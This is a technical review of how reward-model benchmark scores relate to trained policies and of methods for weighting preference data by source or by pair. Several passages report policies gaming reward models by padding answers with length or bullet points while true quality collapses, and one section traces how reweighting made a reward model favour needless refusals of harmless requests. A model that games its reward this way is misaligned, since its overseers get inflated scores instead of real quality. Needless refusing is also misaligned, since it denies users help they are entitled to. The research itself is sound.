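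### Can better tests predict the policy?

Several newer studies compare reward models' benchmark scores with the policies trained against them. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that RewardBench broadly tracks reward model quality, but that a higher score doesn't necessarily produce a better policy on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more than the score. A policy trained against a 7B reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B model.

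*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models with similar accuracy on the pairs in RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B (87.9%) and RRM-32B (88.5%). An 8B policy kept improving when trained against Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B, even though its reward rose steadily in both runs.

The difference seems to come from the reward models' reasons for preferring an answer. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy can exploit this by adding bullet points everywhere. On RewardBench 2, 36.7 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1 percent for Qwen3-14B.

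Training a reward model only to give correct verdicts can raise its benchmark score without making it better for training a policy. Lai and colleagues trained an 8B reward model this way, and its RewardBench 2 accuracy rose from 82.7 to 89.2. The policy trained against it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 achieved using the reward model before this training.

Across the reward models tested, accuracy on three benchmarks correlated with the policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison seems to include only seven reward models, so a correlation of 0.38 could reflect anything from a moderately negative relationship to a strong positive one. The stricter score also relies on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference explanations and judge whether the reward model's reasons match them. It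 can't be applied to standard reward models, which give no reasons.

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, but some mistakes hardly affect policy training and a few even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) instead uses measures that account for the likely harm from each mistake. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ranking accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

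Benchmarks from the intended field may predict a policy's performance better than general ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Such comparisons depend on how researchers score the policy's answers, and scoring is hard in some fields. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling conversations, checks its rankings against best-of-16 results but scores the selected answers with an automatic measure of textual similarity, which the paper acknowledges doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

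### The case for tuning to benchmarks

Benchmarks are hard to give up because they take so little compute. Running an 8B reward model through RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, and one of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs uses as much GPU time as more than 5,000 of these benchmark runs. That makes even a rough filter worth having, and the three low scorers in their PPO table were all reward models that a developer should reject.

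Scores can also rank reward models correctly when the differences in quality are large. The four reward models used to train policies in *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 71.8, 75.3, 75.5 and 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and the resulting policies ranked in the same order for both Llama and Qwen. The original RewardBench ranked the middle two in the wrong order.

Category scores also help diagnose problems with a data source. When Liu and colleagues added adversarial safety pairs to the Skywork mixture, they found in internal tests that general performance fell by more than safety improved. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model had already ranked correctly. This improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere, perhaps because the filter also removed mislabeled pairs. If they had looked only at a single average, they might have dropped the source.

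### A sounder way to tune

These results suggest using benchmark scores to filter candidates, then making the final choice by testing with the policy. The developer should decide how much each domain matters for the intended use before seeing any results. RewardBench 2 gives code zero weight, so someone building a coding assistant would need to add a code test.

Each candidate mixture should get the same number of training runs, and the developer should compare the averages of those runs instead of the best ones. Otherwise the mixture with the most attempts has an unfair advantage. The developer should tune on one benchmark and report results from another, which is run only after the mixture is final. Tuning on half of a benchmark and reporting the other half would keep lucky results on particular questions out of the reported score, but both halves would share the same quirks, such as labels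 from the same judge. The second benchmark should therefore have different prompts and a different way of deciding which answers are correct.

A minimum score for each category prevents a gain in one domain from hiding a loss in another. For instance, the developer might reject any mixture whose safety score falls clearly below that of the current reward model. The minimum has to allow for noise. If true performance hasn't changed and the six category scores vary independently, the chance that at least one falls by more than one standard error of the difference is 65 percent, but the chance that at least one falls by more than two is only 13 percent.

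In the earlier math example, two standard errors is nearly 5 points even with a question-by-question comparison. Detecting a 3-point fall with the same confidence would take about 490 questions instead of 183. If a small loss would matter, as it might for safety, the developer needs a larger test as well as a stricter floor.

The mixtures that pass should then be tested with best-of-N sampling from the intended policy, on prompts like those it will face. If the reward model is meant for PPO, the last two or three candidates also need short PPO runs with the same settings and, if possible, more than one seed. Best-of-N can't replace these runs, because in Malik and colleagues' experiments the reward model that selected answers best was almost useless for training their policy.

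## Can the weights be found automatically?

Algorithms can find useful weights if the developer supplies a target set, a collection of examples of what the reward model should do well. Recent methods have improved reward models by using target sets to weight each source or each preference pair. The gains are largest on data similar to the target set, and performance on other tasks sometimes falls. Few studies have checked whether policies trained with these reward models also improve.

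### Two nested problems

Finding weights means solving one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which looks for the parameters θ that minimize the weighted loss. The outer problem is to choose weights so that the model trained with them does well on the target set:

minimize over w: target loss of θ(w), where θ(w) minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ(θ)

Here i can stand for a source or a single pair.

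Solving the outer problem by trial and error takes one training run for every set of weights. With eight sources and five possible weights for each, that could mean 390,625 runs. Training an 8B reward model took Ai2 64 GPU-hours per pass, so the search would take 25 million GPU-hours. Hand tuning on benchmark scores tries only a tiny fraction of these combinations. The methods below estimate the effect of changing the weights without a full run for every change.

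### Fitting a curve to many small runs

RegMix, a method for pretraining language models, trains many small proxy models on different mixtures, then fits a function that predicts validation loss from the domain weights. Searching that function for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss takes almost no compute. The developer then trains the large model on that mixture.

The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order in small and large runs. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a pretraining counterexample in which the domains' order of importance reversed with ten times as much data.

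The evidence for RegMix comes from pretraining, not reward models. RegMix might suit reward models better in one respect, because preference datasets are small enough for every proxy run to use all the data. But it can only work if the differences between mixtures are larger than the noise between runs. A curve fitted to scores like those in the Tulu 3 table, where two apparently identical mixes differed by a point, would partly fit noise.

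### Raising the weight of the worst domain

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the domain weights during training. It updates the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss and updates the domain weights to raise it, which shifts weight towards the domain with the highest loss. The aim is to minimize the loss on the model's worst domain.

With preference data, the domain with the highest loss may simply have the noisiest labels. The lowest average loss any model can reach is 0.673 on a source whose labels are 60 percent consistent, and 0.056 on one whose labels are 99 percent consistent. Plain group DRO would keep adding weight to the noisy source even after the model had learned all it could from it.

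DoReMi, another pretraining method, corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a reference model:

minimize over θ, maximize over w: Σₛ wₛ × (lossₛ(θ) − lossₛ(reference))

The difference in brackets is the excess loss. In a simple version of the update, each step multiplies a domain's weight by e^(η × excess loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a noisy chat source has a loss of 0.680 and a reference loss of 0.673, while a math source has a loss of 0.300 and a reference loss of 0.100. If the weights start equal and η = 1, one step raises the math weight to 55 percent. If the update used the losses alone, without subtracting the reference losses, it would instead raise the chat weight to 59 percent.

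DoReMi trains a small proxy model, averages the domain weights over that run, and uses the averages to train the large model. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.5B model and found that DoReMi's weights gave better results than the default proportions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The evidence for DoReMi, like that for RegMix, comes from pretraining.

AutoMixAlign (2025) applies the same idea to preference data, but it trains policies with DPO. It first trains a specialist policy for each task and uses the specialists' losses as the reference. It then trains a single policy on all the tasks, giving more weight to those where the policy's loss is furthest above the specialist's. A developer who already has specialist reward models could use their losses in the same way, though this would be a new use of the method.

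### Following the gradient of the target loss

The target loss can also show directly which weights to change. As in the earlier formula for conflicting gradients, what matters is the dot product of two gradients. After one training step of size η, the slope of the target loss with respect to the weight of source s is about

−η × (g_target · gₛ)

Raising a source's weight lowers the target loss if the source's gradient gₛ points in a similar direction to the target's gradient. If the two gradients conflict, the source's weight should decrease.

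Gradients from single batches are noisy, so weights that follow them can swing widely. Yuan and colleagues address this with ByDoRe, a Bayesian method for pretraining. A small network takes the current loss on each domain and outputs a probability distribution over mixtures. The program draws a mixture, trains on it for a step, and updates the network using the gradient of the validation loss, with a penalty for moving far from a uniform distribution. The final weights are the distribution's average. Yuan and colleagues report that ByDoRe matched RegMix's average accuracy on general tasks with 0.8 percent of its training compute.

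*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a target set to weight the training data for a 12B reward model. The data came from five datasets, and each dataset had one weight. The model predicted absolute ratings, so the training loss was squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss.

DORM trains two copies of the reward model side by side, one on the weighted datasets and the other on those datasets plus the target set. If the second copy does worse than the first on a dataset, learning the target set conflicts with learning that dataset, so DORM lowers that dataset's weight. A penalty keeps the weights close to initial estimates, which favor examples where the model is uncertain but its prediction roughly matches the label.

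With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 target examples, DORM scored 91.5 on RewardBench. An ordinary reward model trained on all 60,000 scored 85.6. Each pass took 3.5 hours with DORM, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to label pairs for DPO, and the policy trained on DORM's labels won 61.2 percent of comparisons. Those comparisons were judged by another reward model, which makes the result weaker evidence than a win rate from human judges.

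Some of DORM's advantage may not come from the weights. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 10,000 training labels at random, DORM's lead over ordinary training in a 3B model grew from 2.7 to 3.6 points. Giving each dataset a single weight can't filter out wrong labels scattered across all five datasets. DORM also treats the clean target data separately, and that may have helped instead.

### Balancing gradients without a target

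Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, weighted sources without a target set. Their method, MORE, aims to learn what the sources have in common. For each batch, it computes each source's gradient in the reward model's last layer, then looks for weights that keep the combined gradient small.

Suppose two sources have perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3. The weights that make the combined gradient shortest are 0.9 and 0.1, so the source with the larger gradient loses most of its influence. DoReMi could instead give that source more weight, because a large gradient often means the model still has much to learn from a source.

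MORE hardly changed accuracy. A 7B reward model trained on five sources ranked 72.3 percent of the helpfulness and harmlessness test pairs correctly with MORE and 72.4 percent with ordinary pooling. But MORE reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and how often it was right, from 0.028 to 0.014.

Zeng and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of four answers and fine-tuned a policy on the chosen answers. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with MORE in 45 percent of comparisons and the other policy in 32 percent. Zeng and colleagues credit the better calibration, but MORE must also have changed some of the rankings. Dividing all scores by a positive constant changes calibration too, but it doesn't change which of the four answers scores highest.

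### Learning a weight for every pair

Driss and colleagues learned a separate weight for every pair, using the slope of the target loss with respect to each weight. This slope is called a metagradient when it is calculated through the training process. The earlier one-step formula measures only a pair's immediate effect, while a metagradient over many steps also includes delayed effects, such as a pair helping the model learn from later pairs.

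Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1.
2. Train a small reward model for one segment of the run, usually a tenth.
3. Work backward through the segment to calculate how a slightly higher weight on each pair would have changed the target loss.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that lower the target loss, lower the weights of pairs that raise it, and replace negative weights with zero.
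5. Continue to the next segment with the new weights. At the end of the run, restart the model from the beginning but keep the weights.

Driss and colleagues usually repeated the full run 5 to 15 times. Performance was much worse when they updated the weights after only one or a few training steps, as some earlier methods did.

They trained on the 155,577 Arena votes, using two target sets. The STEM set combines science and coding comparisons from HelpSteer3 with PRM800K math pairs from the Tulu 2.5 data. It has 6,796 pairs for finding the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The Expert set comes from Arena votes on sophisticated questions in specialized fields. It has 3,000 pairs for finding the weights and 547 for testing.

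As mentioned earlier, weighting lowered the 0.5B model's STEM loss from 0.663 to 0.557. This put its loss more than four times as far below the loss from guessing as it was without weights. The unweighted model typically gave the preferred answer a probability of 51.5 percent, and the weighted model 57.3 percent, which is clearly better but still far from reliable. In a separate comparison in the paper, the weighted loss is 0.578 on apparently the same data, so the size of the gain depends on the settings.

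Loss also depends on both how often the model ranks pairs correctly and how confident it is. A model can lower its loss just by becoming less confident where it is often wrong. Reporting accuracy as well would show how much the rankings improved.

### Bot votes and synthetic labels

Driss and colleagues also added the 10,000 bot and adversarial votes that Arena had flagged to sets of 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes, and used the Expert set as the target. Learned weights undid the harm from the flagged votes in almost all cases. The algorithm lowered the weights of the flagged pairs as the search went on, using only the target loss to judge them.

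The synthetic labels came from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human voters on 68 percent of the Arena pairs. Reward models were trained on 45,000 human-labeled pairs, on 110,000 different pairs labeled by Gemini, and on both sets together.

Without weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on the Expert test. Adding the synthetic Gemini labels raised the loss, though it stayed below that of a model trained on Gemini labels alone. With learned weights, the combined set gave the lowest loss overall, so the Gemini labels contained useful information that didn't improve the model under equal weighting.

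This experiment doesn't show that the developer needs a weight for every pair. Gemini's labels made up 71 percent of the combined set, and a single lower weight for all of them might have recovered part of the gain.

### Reusing the weights on larger models

A weight for each pair can't be applied to new pairs, so Driss and colleagues also learned a formula that computes the weight from the text:

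weight = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that a text embedding model produces to represent the prompt and both answers. The search finds a and b, which together contain 4,609 numbers however many pairs there are. In tests with about 45,000 pairs, the formula worked about as well as separate weights.

Weights learned on the 0.5B model also lowered the STEM loss of the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models, with no further search. A formula learned on a smaller set of votes and applied to all 155,577 votes lowered it too. All four models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so these results don't show whether the weights would help a model from another family.

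The target can also be something other than a loss on pairs. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues looked for weights that made the reward model rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's voters did. Across nine sets of chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. But training the reward model directly on a similar ranking measure worked worse than training it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

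### Is it better to train on the target data?

A developer with a few thousand good STEM pairs could simply add them to the training data. Driss and colleagues tested this and two alternatives with 33,000 Arena votes and up to 6,796 STEM pairs. They trained on all the STEM pairs, used all of them as the target set, or used 250 as the target set and trained on the rest.

Keeping 250 pairs as the target gave the lowest test loss at every budget. This is encouraging for developers with little specialist data, because they can train on most of it and still learn weights from the rest. But the run without learned weights gave every pair equal weight, so the comparison doesn't show how close a simple alternative, such as counting each STEM pair several times, would have come to learned weights.

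Driss and colleagues didn't train any policies or test best-of-N selection. They also don't report how the reward model tuned for STEM ranks ordinary chat answers. Since the search minimizes only the loss on STEM, it could have made the model worse at chat without changing the reported result.

### Estimating influence from a trained model

Influence methods estimate how much each training pair affects the target loss without searching over repeated runs. Most use gradients from a trained model or a few saved versions of it, then keep only the pairs with the best scores.

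Driss and colleagues compared their method with three of these on the STEM target. The best, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619 when it kept 90 percent of the pairs. Standard influence functions reached 0.627 and TracIn 0.643, also at 90 percent.

When they kept only 10 percent, all three had losses between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. One likely reason is answer length. The shorter answer won 40 percent of the original pairs but 81 percent of the pairs that TracIn kept. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn that shorter answers are better, then make confident mistakes on the many STEM pairs where the longer answer wins.

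### Using susceptibilities to reduce style bias

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used a different influence estimate to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. They trained a Gemma 2 9B model on the Skywork preference pairs, then used a noisy form of gradient descent to produce 400 slightly different versions of it. They measured each version's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench.

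If the versions with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help with hard comparisons. The measure of this effect is called the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

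The team then aimed for a higher loss on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where style favors the correct answer, and a lower loss on the normal and hard comparisons. They used a matrix calculation to find the smallest set of weight changes that should produce these shifts. They scaled the changes up, added them to 1, and retrained the model with the resulting weights. When a weight was negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value.

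They also tried a more detailed target, with separate goals for chat, code, math, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds.

| Measure | Equal weights | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
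| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The simple target raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 14.2 points but lowered it on the easy ones by almost as much. Accuracy on the normal comparisons fell slightly, so the reward model favored elaborate answers less but didn't get better at judging their content. That could still help keep a policy from learning to write needlessly long answers, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one.

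The gain also varied by domain. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 in chat but only from 29.1 to 29.4 in code. Weighting by answer length alone worked much worse than using susceptibilities, so the susceptibilities reflect more than length.

### Tracing a side effect to its pairs

The simple target reduced accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on easy comparisons involving harmless requests that sound dangerous. In these comparisons, the preferred answer is a helpful reply and the rejected one is a shorter refusal.

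Wang and colleagues traced the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was an answer at least twice as long. These pairs can teach a reward model not to favor needless refusals, but the algorithm also treated them as examples of a preference for longer answers. It reversed the labels of 27 percent of them and gave them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs.

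Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two-thirds of the damage and kept the whole improvement on hard comparisons. This is good evidence that the reduced weights caused much of the problem. Another advantage of weighting each pair separately is that the developer can inspect the pairs that lost weight and correct a specific mistake.

The detailed target avoided most of this damage without manual correction, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It also reversed the labels of 18 percent of the training pairs, compared with 5 percent for the simple target. Some of the original labels were probably correct, so the weights may have improved RM-Bench scores partly by training the model on wrong preferences.

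The same weights raised hard accuracy on other Gemma 2 models by 16.0 points at 2B and 13.6 at 27B. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points. Weights found on a small model may therefore transfer well within a model family but need checking in a different family.

Style bias can also be reduced in other ways. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, which raised hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on other reward models without retraining. Better data can achieve more. A *Skywork-Reward-V2* model with only 0.6 billion parameters scores 54.8 on the hard comparisons, close to the reweighted 9B model, and the 8B Llama version scores 86.5.

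### One weight per source or one per pair?

These are the four methods that researchers have tested on reward models:

| Method | One weight for each | Target | Compute | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | Source | None | Extra gradients for the last layer | Fine-tuning on the best of four answers |
| DORM | Source | 3,500 to 10,000 examples | 46% more time per pass | DPO |
| Metagradients | Pair, or a formula | 3,000 or 6,796 pairs | 58 GPU-hours for a 0.5B model on 77,000 pairs | None |
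| Susceptibilities | Pair | RM-Bench | About 2,000 GPU-hours for a 9B model | None |

Source weights are easy to inspect and apply to new data from the same source. The search also chooses only a handful of numbers, which limits how much it can overfit the target set. But source weights can't remove individual bad pairs from a source. In the bot experiment, a developer who didn't know which votes came from bots couldn't have put them in a separate source.

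Pair weights avoid this problem, but they need more compute and a more careful check for overfitting. A formula like the one Driss and colleagues used is a compromise, since it has fewer parameters to learn and works on new pairs. They didn't report a version with one weight per source, so their results don't show how much of the gain depended on finer weights.

The metagradient search takes 58 GPU-hours, as the table shows, which is slightly less than one pass takes for Ai2's 8B reward models. Computing susceptibilities takes far more compute, but a developer can reuse the resulting weights on other models in the family.

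### Overfitting to the target set

Learning 155,577 weights from 3,000 target pairs means fitting about 52 weights per pair. When Driss and colleagues did this with the Expert set, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later updates made it worse as the weights overfitted the target. They used 100 separate pairs to decide when to stop. So few pairs give a noisy signal, so a developer with more data should set aside more.

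More target data helped DORM. With 50,000 training examples, its RewardBench score rose from 90.2 with 3,500 target examples to 91.5 with 10,000.

The susceptibility experiments have a more basic problem, because RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, so some of the 14.2-point gain may be specific to its 1,327 prompts. Wang and colleagues also looked at RewardBench 2 scores when they chose their settings, so that benchmark wasn't a fully independent check either.

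### Who chooses the target?

A learned weight measures how useful data is for one target, not its general quality. For example, DORM lowered the weight of OffsetBias, the source of well-written but wrong answers, from 0.16 to 0.06, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of noisy data. The susceptibility method instead raised the weights of OffsetBias pairs on average, because those pairs reduced the model's preference for elaborate style.

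The two methods also disagreed about Magpie data, though they used different versions of it. DORM raised the Magpie weight from 0.22 to 0.31. Magpie pairs generally reduced the loss on RM-Bench, but the susceptibility method lowered their weights because they helped most with the easy comparisons.

Someone has to choose the target in each case, and that choice sets the balance between domains. DORM's target set apparently had equal numbers of examples from all five datasets. The STEM target's balance between math and code depends on how many pairs its two sources happened to contain. Group DRO and DoReMi don't need target proportions, but someone still has to divide the data into domains. If a developer splits code into Python and Java but keeps math as one domain, a weak result in either language can get as much weight as a weak result in all of math.

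The target also has to include the abilities that the developer wants to keep. Harmless requests that sound dangerous account for only 157 of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts. When the simple target pooled them with everything else, the algorithm could gain more on other prompts than it lost on these, and giving them their own goals prevented this loss. A developer using any of these methods should therefore list the important domains separately in the target, including those where the reward model already does well.
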